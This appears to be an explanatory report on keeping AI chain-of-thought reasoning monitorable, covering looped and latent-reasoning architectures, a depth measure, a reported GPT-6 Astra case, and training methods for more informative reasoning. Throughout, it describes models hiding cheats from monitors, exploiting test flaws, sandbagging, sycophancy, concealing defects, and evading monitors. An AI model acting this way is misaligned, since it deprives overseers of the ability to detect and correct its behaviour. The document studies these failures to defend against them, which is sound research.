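A developer could measure the effect of public writing about monitoring by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with that writing in its data and one without, and comparing their reasoning after the same later training. This would be expensive at full scale, and a small version might show no effect because a small model may be unable to use the material. Withholding research from publication would also hinder outside researchers, who found several of the weaknesses in current monitoring by building on published tests.

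## Architectures that reason without writing

Developers can also change a model's design so that it has to write less. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. Latent reasoning goes further, replacing written tokens with activations over many steps.

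### Repeating layers before the next token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model with recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has eight layers and produces each token in three stages:

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers at each position.
2. Four middle layers transform these numbers, and the result goes back to the start of the same four layers. Each time round, the model also feeds in the output of the opening layers again, so that it keeps hold of the original text.
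3. After a set number of loops, two closing layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, the numbers pass through

2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132

layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

In the earlier squaring example, a model with 100 layers could square a number 50 times before it had to write down the result. If it ran all its layers twice before writing, it could do 100 squarings per round and finish 500 in five rounds instead of ten. A monitor would still see a result after each round, but each result would cover twice as much hidden work.

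Looping appeals to developers because it adds computation without adding weights, which take up a lot of memory. Developers can also choose the number of loops when they run the model and use more for harder problems. Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests rose as it looped more, up to roughly the amount of computation that a model with 50 billion parameters would use, though this does not mean it was as good as an ordinary model of that size. Each loop takes time, as an extra layer would.

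### Replacing the text with internal states

The standard example of latent reasoning is Coconut, a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). After reading the question, the model takes the list of numbers its last layer produces and feeds it back in as the next input, without converting it into a token. After several of these steps, it returns to ordinary text and writes its answer. The researchers trained the model on examples with written reasoning, gradually replacing the written steps with internal ones.

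Ten latent steps would be enough for all 500 squarings, and a monitor would see none of the intermediate results. A looped model must write a token after its last loop, but a latent reasoner can continue for as many steps as its developer allows without writing one.

Internal states can also carry far more information than tokens. Gemma 3-1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token can carry at most 18 bits. Its internal state at each position has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total, which is 1,024 times as much. A model would not use all of that capacity well, but it could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence usually commits it to one.

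Latent reasoning seems to help most on problems that involve searching. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small, old model. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through many linked statements, Coconut scored 97.0%, against 77.5% for a written chain of thought, and generated about 14 steps and tokens instead of 49. On school mathematics problems it was also much quicker, at about 8 steps and tokens instead of 25, but less accurate, scoring 34.1% against 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning. Training is slower, because the model has to compute latent steps one after another, while it can process a written example all at once.

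Latent states are hard to read because training can shape them in whatever way best suits the next pass, and nothing ties them to the ordinary meanings of words. Training traces each error back through the calculations that led to it and adjusts them slightly. In a written chain of thought, this tracing stops at each token, because the choice of one word over another can't be adjusted by small amounts. In a latent reasoner, the tracing continues from each step to the one before, so training can reshape the states passed between them.

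Several designs lie between Coconut and ordinary text. In a guide to measuring hidden reasoning, Redwood Research describes a model that reasons in invented tokens with no set meaning, and others that feed back a blend of several likely words. Another design, the full-bandwidth transformer, writes normal text but also passes an internal state alongside it. A monitor could then read a fluent chain of thought while much of the reasoning passed through the internal state.

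### Counting the hidden steps

Opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of the longest path of computation that avoids any readable step, puts these designs on one scale.

Counting in layers gives a rough idea of the differences. An ordinary transformer with 100 layers has a depth of about 100, and stays there however long it reasons, because each written token starts the count again. If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth is about 200. If it reasons through 1,000 latent steps and writes nothing readable in between, the depth is

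100 × 1,000 = 100,000

and it keeps growing with every further step. Writing some text on the side would not lower this figure as long as a path through the internal states remained open.

The count depends on what qualifies as readable. Redwood Research accepts a token only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, including prose, code and images. Redwood also requires that the developer not add new kinds of output to carry the reasoning or retrain the model to use its words as a code for something else. Coconut fails this test, as do the invented and blended tokens.

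Redwood's version of the measure also replaces layers, which differ from one design to another, with elementary operations that each combine two numbers into one. Most of the work in a transformer consists of long sums, and a computer can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of how many numbers there are. For a standard transformer this leads to approximately

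depth = layers × (4 · log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

where width is how many numbers the model keeps at each position, length is the number of tokens in the sequence, and each logarithm is rounded up. For 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of about a million tokens, the depth is

100 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 8,900

Looping the whole model twice would double this to 17,800, and 1,000 latent steps would raise it to 8.9 million. Redwood Research found none above 17,000 among open models that reason in writing, and would be surprised if any company's secret design exceeded twice that.

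Ordinary transformers deepen slowly even when developers make them much larger, because most of the growth goes into other dimensions. In open models, depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters active in each pass. Standard advice for efficient training is to raise that number with the square root of training compute, so depth should rise with the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which gives

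5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

or 22% more depth a year. At that rate depth takes more than three years to double, whereas a developer who loops a model can double it in a single release.

A developer can calculate this figure from the design before training begins, so it is a natural candidate for the disclosure that Redwood wants from AI companies. Tests of monitorability require a trained model, and their results depend on which tasks the developer picks.

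### What a depth figure leaves out

Depth is a poor measure for groups of agents that exchange internal states. Suppose 1,000 agents work in parallel, each reasoning through 1,000 latent steps, and send each other messages in English. The depth is about 100,000. If they instead exchange internal states as they work, the depth may hardly change, because they are all working at the same time. But a thousand times as much computation is now connected without readable text, and a monitor can no longer follow what the agents tell each other. Redwood Research therefore suggests also measuring the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. It expects that companies that already had deeply recurrent models would find it easy to connect them this way.

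The measure also doesn't capture most of what training does to a chain of thought. The depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns the text into gibberish, because the tokens began as ordinary language. It also stays the same if a developer trains the model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps. Redwood accepts this limitation because companies can calculate the figure in advance, and wants them to track it alongside tests of monitorability and of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

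Some models look deeper than they are in any way that matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, adjusts a small table of numbers over and over in each of its 61 layers. It does so twice per layer, at a depth of 100 each time, which adds

100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200

to the path. Each adjustment handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing that the model has learned, so it could not hide a plan. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is a less clear case. It has extra depth because of an attention method that updates a running internal summary of the text, and Redwood considers this somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth in ordinary layers. Both distortions are small next to the jump that latent reasoning would bring, but they are large enough to confuse a comparison between two looped models.

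### The report about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Around the same time, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. According to the report, the technique had improved Astra's performance, and the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers pushed the technique much further.

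OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out anything like 1,000 latent steps per answer, but Astra could still use loops, which need not make a model deeper. For example, a developer could replace 120 layers with 60 layers that run twice.

It also allows for a large increase over Astra's immediate predecessors. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best earlier models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If one of them had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has close to twice GPT-4's, Astra is almost three times as deep as that model. At the ordinary growth rate of 22% a year, depth would take more than five years to increase that much.

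Pachocki's reply reassured some researchers whom the report had alarmed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers but thought a slide towards many loops would be very bad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also worried most about the next step, in which a company scales up the hidden reasoning until the model does nearly all its thinking there. OpenAI staff feared that rivals would abandon readable reasoning in the mistaken belief that OpenAI already had.

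### How Astra's reasoning changed

For Astra's system card, OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its usual monitorability tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the monitor, and OpenAI gave it either the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything. Astra scored lower than its predecessor when the monitor had only the chain of thought, and generally also when it had everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor had only the actions and answers.

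Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. They left out evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, and on several tests with longer reasoning it largely closed.

Length did not explain everything. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning presented each answer as if Astra had reached it independently. Compared with its predecessor, Astra mentioned the opinion more often in its final answers but was less open about it in its reasoning. In a coding test with no honest solution, Astra tended to describe its workaround as a normal way of organising code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote plainly that it was getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate hiding.

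The rise in CoT controllability was larger. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, and Astra writes shorter ones, so OpenAI compared only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens to avoid exaggerating Astra's advantage. Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9% of these chains, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight instruction types that OpenAI reported.

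In one example, OpenAI asked which official had a certain nickname and told the models to think about anything else. Astra's two predecessors reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. It could do this partly because it can control what it writes in its chain of thought, and partly because it could recall the name without writing anything.

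AISI found the same two changes before release. In its silent mathematics tests, Astra had an even chance of solving problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. In AISI's own controllability test, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. AISI could still generally follow Astra's reasoning, though it was more compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

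When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, Astra did so more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise long reasoning that a task required. This is consistent with Astra still being limited in how far it can reason without writing.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI mainly credits Astra's greater general capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives several reasons why the company can rely less and less on chains of thought. Better pretraining makes models smarter without written reasoning, and models are getting better at thinking about and steering their own reasoning. They also now mix that reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to keep the chain of thought free of training pressure.

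Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture. OpenAI's denial in the system card is narrower, covering only controllability and not silent ability. OpenAI found in its lifecycle study that some architecture changes improve silent ability. Astra's control rose together with its silent ability, so if silent ability drives control, a change in architecture could have affected control indirectly. OpenAI may have internal comparisons that rule this out.

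Critics reply that general capability alone can't explain so large a change. One of them expected, from Astra's other abilities, a silent mathematics score of 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI measured 30.9. Draganover's analysis, which used different benchmarks, also placed Astra well above the trend for models that predict text equally well. Critics also note that control fell during reinforcement learning in OpenAI's March study but rose in Astra, which suggests that something in the training had changed too. They suspect recurrent depth, accidental grading of the reasoning (which OpenAI thinks unlikely), and training text that describes how companies monitor their models.

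They also note that monitorability fell most on tests of behaviour a model has reason to conceal, such as destructive actions. Astra might have learned to leave misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. But the drop could also occur if the incriminating decision is the easy part of the task, because a more capable model can make easy decisions without writing them down.

Redwood Research calls the cause unclear and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. That seems fair for silent ability, where there is a clear mechanism and two separate comparisons put Astra above the trend. It is harder to say how much depth contributed, because doubling a model's depth does not simply let it solve problems that take people twice as long. An eightfold rise therefore can't be divided neatly between architecture and pretraining. The case that architecture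 raised controllability is weaker, since it depends on a correlation and on a link that OpenAI disputes.

GPT-6 Sol, whose results OpenAI added to the card on September 22, offers a partial check. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 23.2% of the time, only modestly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It could alternate capital and lowercase letters while it reasoned, but it kept working on the question when OpenAI told it to think about something else. OpenAI also found that it was not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at cyberattacks, so a small change in capability, at least in that field, went with a small change in control. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but it would fit the critics' equally well if GPT-6 Sol loops less than Astra or not at all.

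OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Draganover's analysis put the new GPT-6.2 Astra far above the trend too. Astra's unusual ability to reason silently has therefore lasted beyond its first version, which makes contamination of a single test a less likely explanation. To find out how much of this ability comes from looping, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and compare their silent reasoning and their control over what they write.

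## Training that rewards informative reasoning

Better pretraining, shorter reasoning and looped architectures can all make a chain of thought less informative, as a side effect of making models more capable or cheaper. Several research groups are working on training methods meant to make the reasoning a better guide to what the model does.

The penalty in OpenAI's 2025 experiment favored reasoning that looked innocent, whereas a reward for informative reasoning favors text that tells a reader what the model is about to do, even if it is about to cheat. In the DeepMind framework's terms, the two parts of the reward need not conflict, because a model can cheat, write that it is cheating, and earn both. But this usually means rewarding the reasoning directly, which OpenAI and Anthropic have rules against, and a model may learn to write whatever a grader judges to be open.

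One approach is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges its behaviour correctly. *Reasoning under pressure* tested this in 2025. Bakker and Anwar describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model too little information about how to change its text. The approach also needs labelled examples of the misbehaviour, so it can't cover misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

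### Reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* avoids labels by rewarding the mutual information between a model's chain of thought and its output, which measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model is equally likely to write an honest program or a cheat. The mutual information is one bit if the chain of thought always reveals which one the model will write, and zero if the chain of thought reads the same in both cases. For a prompt X, chain of thought Z and output O, the quantity is written I(O; Z | X).

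To estimate it, the model answers the same prompt n times, each time with a new chain of thought. The reward for run i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The first term in the brackets measures how probable the output is after its own chain of thought. The second measures how probable it is on average across all n chains of thought.

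For example, if n is 4 and a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275. The part in brackets is then log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the program were equally probable after all four, the reward would be zero. General remarks about fixing bugs therefore get no reward, because they could come before almost any program.

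In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had already used this reward alongside a monitor's penalty. One of their tasks was a set of hard mathematics problems with a flaw that made the checker accept any negative number. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for passing the check learned to exploit the flaw while writing reasoning that looked legitimate, and adding a monitor's penalty made its reasoning even more misleading. When the researchers added the mutual information reward, the model never learned to exploit the flaw. In another task, translating mathematics into formal code, the reward reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

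They also proved that some mutual information is necessary, but not sufficient, for the chain of thought to give a monitor information that the prompt doesn't. For example, a chain of thought might reveal which variable names a program will use but nothing about whether it cheats. The reward also depends on how well the chain of thought predicts what the model will do, not on whether it explains why. If a model follows a professor's hint that the answer is C, but its chain of thought reaches C on other grounds, the answer is still easy to predict, so the reward gives the model little incentive to mention the professor.

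Bakker and Anwar turned the reward into a separate training stage, with no reward for right answers and no monitor, and added two safeguards. They cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of each group earns nothing extra, which directs training towards the least informative reasoning. They also limit how much the model's outputs after a given chain of thought can differ from the starting model's. Without that limit, a model could earn the full reward by using a private code, such as writing an honest plan before every cheat and a plan to cheat before every honest solution. The limit makes it harder for the model to invent a new code, but would not remove one it already had.

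### Repairing three damaged models

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse.

In one experiment, they trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly about science questions. A judge model scored how complete and readable the model's reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after this training. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered less on material outside the training set, at 42.4% on a general knowledge test and 23.6% on competition mathematics. Just rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this experiment, so this is the least persuasive of the three results.

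The second was a small Qwen model that had learned to pass the programming tests it could see while hiding its cheating from a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4%. Fully correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. A version rewarded only for length wrote just as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats.

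To find out why a reward that did not target honesty made the model more honest, the researchers gave the repaired model's reasoning to the original cheating model to write code from. The cheating model solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 12.0% using its own reasoning. It could already write correct programs when given a real plan, and training had made such plans more common. If the model had only known how to cheat, it might have learned to cheat openly instead.

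The third model, another gpt-oss-120b, played a customer service agent. Training on invented documents had taught it to deny product defects and to hide this from a monitor. The new training cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method also worked on an undamaged model, a 7-billion-parameter version of R1. On harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the model's reasoning became shorter.

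Training largely preserved ability. The undamaged gpt-oss-120b went from 50.4% to 49.6% on science questions and from 77.9% to 80.8% in competition mathematics. Without the limit on drift, however, a compressed model's science score dropped to 27.4%, and its reasoning was nearly four times as long as with the limit. The method also has to score every output against every chain of thought in its group, which would require a lot of computation for agents that take many steps.

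### Paying for disclosure

Mutual information does not capture the model's reasons, which Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) train for directly in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They write each task in two versions, one with a planted influence. The influence may be extra evidence (such as a new medical finding), a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, or an incentive to lie.

In their reinforcement learning method, a judge model looks at the answer alone to decide whether it follows the influence. In a separate call, it looks at the reasoning alone to decide whether the model cites the influence and commits to following it. The two verdicts set the reward:

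| | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows it | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not follow it | −2 | 0 |

A model can therefore lose points either by hiding an influence or by claiming one that did not affect its answer. But the table also rewards some behaviour over other behaviour. If a model follows the influence and discloses it with probability q, its average reward is

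4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2

A model that ignores the influence, and does not claim to follow it, gets a reward of 0. Following the influence earns more on average once the disclosure rate, q, exceeds one third. The average reward for following is 1 when q is 50% and 3.4 when q is 90%. The training algorithm compares each run with the average for its group, but this does not change which choice earns more reward. As training makes the model disclose the influence more often, it also strengthens the incentive to follow it.

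This does no harm when the model is given a new medical finding, since a good doctor would follow it too. But when the model is under pressure to lie, it earns the most reward by lying and explaining why. Fu and colleagues point out that a deceptive answer alone does not earn the top reward, because the reasoning must also disclose the motive. That requirement addresses the worry about hidden deception, but the training may still encourage open deception.

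One example concerns a company whose privacy app secretly collects data. The original model's reasoning rejected deceiving customers, but its answer advertised privacy anyway. After reinforcement learning, the model gave the same kind of answer, and its reasoning included the sentence "This instruction overrides the ethical implications of the deception." This is progress because a monitor can now detect the problem, but it is a bad principle for a model to learn.

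The main results cannot show how far training pushed the models towards following the influence, because they include monitorability scores but not how often the models followed it. They also don't include the effect on ordinary ability. Switching to the reward used by Anwar and colleagues, +1 when a monitor's verdict is right and −1 when it is wrong, would not make the table neutral between following and ignoring. Following would yield 2q − 1 and ignoring would yield 1, so the reward would favour ignoring, even when the influence is good evidence. A developer could instead compare only runs that gave the same answer, so that disclosure affects the reward but the choice of answer does not.

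The paper's two other methods avoid the problem. In both, a copy of the original model receives private guidance to explain how it treats the influence, including when it rejects that influence. The student model either imitates the copy's examples or learns from the copy's token-by-token predictions on the student's own text.

Fu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, and tested them on 12 tasks with three monitors. They also corrected a weakness in OpenAI's scoring. In the earlier sandbagging example, the monitor flags half of the wrong answers, and the instruction caused at least 62.5% of them. OpenAI's detection rate of 0.8 rests on the generous assumption that the monitor's hits fell on answers the instruction had caused. On the opposite assumption the rate is

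(0.5 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.625 = 0.2

The true rate could lie anywhere between.

The scores rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor under the generous assumption, and in 26 under the strict one, but the gains varied widely. With reinforcement learning and gpt-oss-120b as the monitor, Mistral's generous score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100, while the larger Qwen model's rose from 73.5 to 74.3. Imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning on the Qwen models, though not on Mistral. This suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit without rewarding models for following bad influences, although the comparison did not match the methods for data or computing power.

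### Letting a reader predict what would have happened

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour in a slightly different situation. Hase and Potts (2026) use this test to train models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The model answers a question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the answer and reasoning given with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. The reasoning becomes a good training example if it leads to a correct prediction and a bad one if it misleads the simulator.

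When the simulator predicts incorrectly from the model's reasoning, the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original less likely. On a general knowledge test, this method took two hours to reach a level of monitorability that took reinforcement learning alone more than ten hours. It also generalized better to kinds of cues the model had not trained on.

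In one example, a user describes eating a donut her husband had been saving and says she thinks she did nothing wrong. The original gpt-oss-120b agreed without mentioning her opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that most people would call this inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model is as sycophantic as before, but a monitor can now see the sycophancy in its reasoning. Hase and Potts deliberately reward accurate accounts of what influenced the model without taking a position on what should influence it.

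On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. No prompt raised it nearly as much, even one that described the test to the model in detail. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve on these cue tests, so the gain came from the reasoning. Accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 percentage points, even though the training did not reward correct answers. The method helped Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, more than it helped the 4-billion-parameter version.

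But the improvement was narrow. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes, such as asking the same question about different things or reversing "most" and "least". This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on either cues or varied changes did not help with the other.

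Training models on cues that favour an answer did little to make them disclose cues against one. The combined score for detecting cues in favour rose from 34% to 72%, but the score for cues against, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%. The researchers suspect this is partly because language models generally have difficulty with negation.

### Changing the route instead of the reward

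When a transformer writes its answer, it can draw on both the prompt and the chain of thought. If a hint in the prompt leads directly to a high-reward answer, ordinary training strengthens that direct route, and the reasoning can proceed as if the hint were not there. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, May 2026) presents methods that weaken the direct route without changing the reward, so that more of the relevant information has to pass through the reasoning.

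The model still writes its answers in the usual way and earns the usual reward. The methods differ only in how they update the weights afterwards:

- The update mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens while the update is being computed.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation unchanged but stops training from strengthening the connection between answer and prompt.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
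- FACT disturbs the model's internal picture of the prompt in the most damaging direction, so that relying on it directly becomes less useful.

In an arithmetic test, Gemma 3-1B was given a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess and rarely mention it. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also made it better at resisting wrong guesses.

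In a programming experiment with 4- and 12-billion-parameter models, every method still led to widespread cheating. The models passed the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table, and only about 32% of the smaller model's programs passed the hidden tests. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the table. It often did after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but the gradient mask made little difference.

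The last test comes closest to everyday training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only afterwards. Models with ordinary training and with CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often. When they followed a hint, models with ordinary training mentioned it less and less as training went on, while models with CoT Gradient mentioned it in about 90% of their chains of thought. Accuracy without hints was the same for both, so CoT Gradient did not visibly reduce ability. The researchers did not use the two masks here because they need too much memory and computing power for long reasoning.

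### Openness or a performance of openness

The main objection to these methods, especially the three that reward particular kinds of text, is that a model may learn to write what its reader wants to see. Korbak and colleagues valued the chain of thought partly because it had not been trained to please anyone. A model rewarded for writing "I followed the professor" may learn to write it whether or not it is true.

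False confessions are the easier failure to detect, and the evidence on them is fairly reassuring. Fu and colleagues penalise them, Hase and Potts kept false alarms very low on their logic questions, and the repaired programming model in *Monitorability Is Trainable* produced only slightly more false alarms than it did before the repair.

Selective confession is more worrying. A model might disclose the kinds of influence that training covered and omit the rest, while its apparent candour leads readers to assume it has disclosed everything. The results from Hase and Potts look rather like this, since their models learned to admit to one kind of cue and hardly improved on another. This need not involve any intention to hide things, but a developer who had tested only the first kind of cue would have been far too confident in the models' disclosures.

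Bakker and Anwar reply that their reward doesn't target any particular misbehaviour or use a monitor, so the model has no particular reader to please or evade. The model could still game the reward, most simply by copying the answer into its reasoning. When they removed the copied answers, monitors did almost as well as before.

Anwar and colleagues tried to get gpt-oss-120b to game the reward by telling it how the reward worked. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1% under one prompt and 26.0% under another, but a judge model flagged deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases. They conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward much. However, the estimated mutual information was about a quarter higher under the first prompt, so the copying may have increased the reward a little.

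Better evidence comes from tests of whether the reasoning affects the answer, since reasoning written only for show would not. Jia and colleagues changed the hint in either the prompt or the chain of thought and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had more effect than the reasoning. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning had at least about as much effect as the prompt, while FACT helped less consistently. Bakker and Anwar cut the reasoning short and found that, after their training, it influenced the outcome more in the programming and customer service tests, but not on the harmful requests.

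Training for monitorability also makes monitorability harder to measure, because a high score means less once training has aimed at something close to it. Bakker and Anwar warn that good benchmark results could create misplaced confidence. A developer could follow Anthropic's practice of keeping some monitors out of training, and could also reserve whole categories of influence for testing. The methods of Jia and colleagues fit most easily with the existing norm because they don't grade the reasoning.

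### From small models to frontier ones

The models in these experiments may have had too little control over their reasoning to fake openness. On the CoT-Control test, the original gpt-oss-120b followed instructions about its reasoning 3.2% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9% of the time on OpenAI's version. The two figures come from different sets of questions and lengths of reasoning, but the gap is very large. If a model can barely shape its reasoning when asked, its failure to fake openness is weak evidence about a model that can. Bakker and Anwar found that, after allowing for length, their training had not noticeably increased this control in the compressed models. They note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed, and that nobody has tested whether their method makes such a model more inclined to be open.

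The misbehaviour was also simple, and the researchers knew what to look for. The models followed a hint, stored test answers in a table or denied a defect. An agent working for days might have mixed motives or make a harmful choice in a single step. Anwar and colleagues also caution that their theory covers properties of the output and may not extend to properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of being tested. Fu and colleagues did not instruct their models to hide an influence or evade a monitor during testing.

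The experiments also don't show how long the gains last. A commercial developer might add one of these stages and then train the model further for helpfulness or safety. If that later training penalised admissions of cheating in the answers, feedback spillover could teach the model to leave them out of its reasoning again. Keeping the reasoning and answering models separate might reduce this, but none of these papers tried it. Bakker and Anwar list continued training and attempts at evasion among the open questions, particularly as models get better at working without a chain of thought.

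## Why competition favours less readable reasoning

The monitorability tax is the total performance, money and time a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. A rival that avoids these losses may be able to sell a better or cheaper model. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept designs that people can monitor, but each developer may abandon them for fear of losing to the others. The difficulty of solving this problem depends on the size of the tax, which Delaney and colleagues weigh against the benefit of monitoring to society.

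### What the tax consists of

Part of the tax is the cost of generating the reasoning. One method that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested shortened Olmo's reasoning by about 70% but made it much less faithful. A lab that kept the longer reasoning would have to generate about 3.3 times as many tokens (1 / 0.3). But other methods shortened another model's reasoning without this loss of faithfulness, so a careful lab can avoid some of the cost. Running a smaller model for longer also costs extra, and OpenAI has said that developers may need to accept that cost to deploy models safely as the stakes rise.

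A lab that keeps its models' reasoning in text also gives up whatever it could gain by moving it elsewhere. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power each prompt needs, and that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models. The available figures for looping are modest. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters, so a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. A commenter on the same post estimates that a looped model called Loopie gains about 30% in computing speed, and calls this "not world-changing".

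Latent reasoning might bring far larger efficiency gains. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes a test on GPT-2 in which latent reasoning needed only a third to a tenth as many reasoning tokens for roughly the same performance. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, though, and Meta's Coconut lost accuracy on school mathematics. According to *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a co-author of the *Policy Options* report informally asked some technical AI safety people how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reaches human-level generality. The median answer was ten times, but answers varied hugely. The post also offers a guess that labs could no longer coordinate if the gain were more than about three times. On current estimates, the gain from loops is well below that threshold, but latent reasoning might exceed it.

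Rules against grading the chain of thought also prevent labs from using rewards that might improve the model, as OpenAI's penalty on suspicious reasoning did at first. The resulting disadvantage is hard to measure but probably smaller than it looks, since OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

Finally, a lab that wants to keep its model's reasoning readable may have to repeat a training run that damaged it. The later the lab discovers the problem, the more computing it wastes. If it finds out at the end, it has to redo the whole run and delay the release while its rivals carry on. A participant in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* calls redoing a run or reversing a change of architecture "incredibly expensive". The same person expects labs to settle for halfway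 measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, because by then many people will have worked hard on the model and want to release it.

Labs may also get the evidence too late. A new architecture might make little difference to silent reasoning at first but make it improve faster with each generation. A lab would need several generations to notice, and by then it might depend too heavily on the architecture to give it up.

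### Two labs with the same temptation

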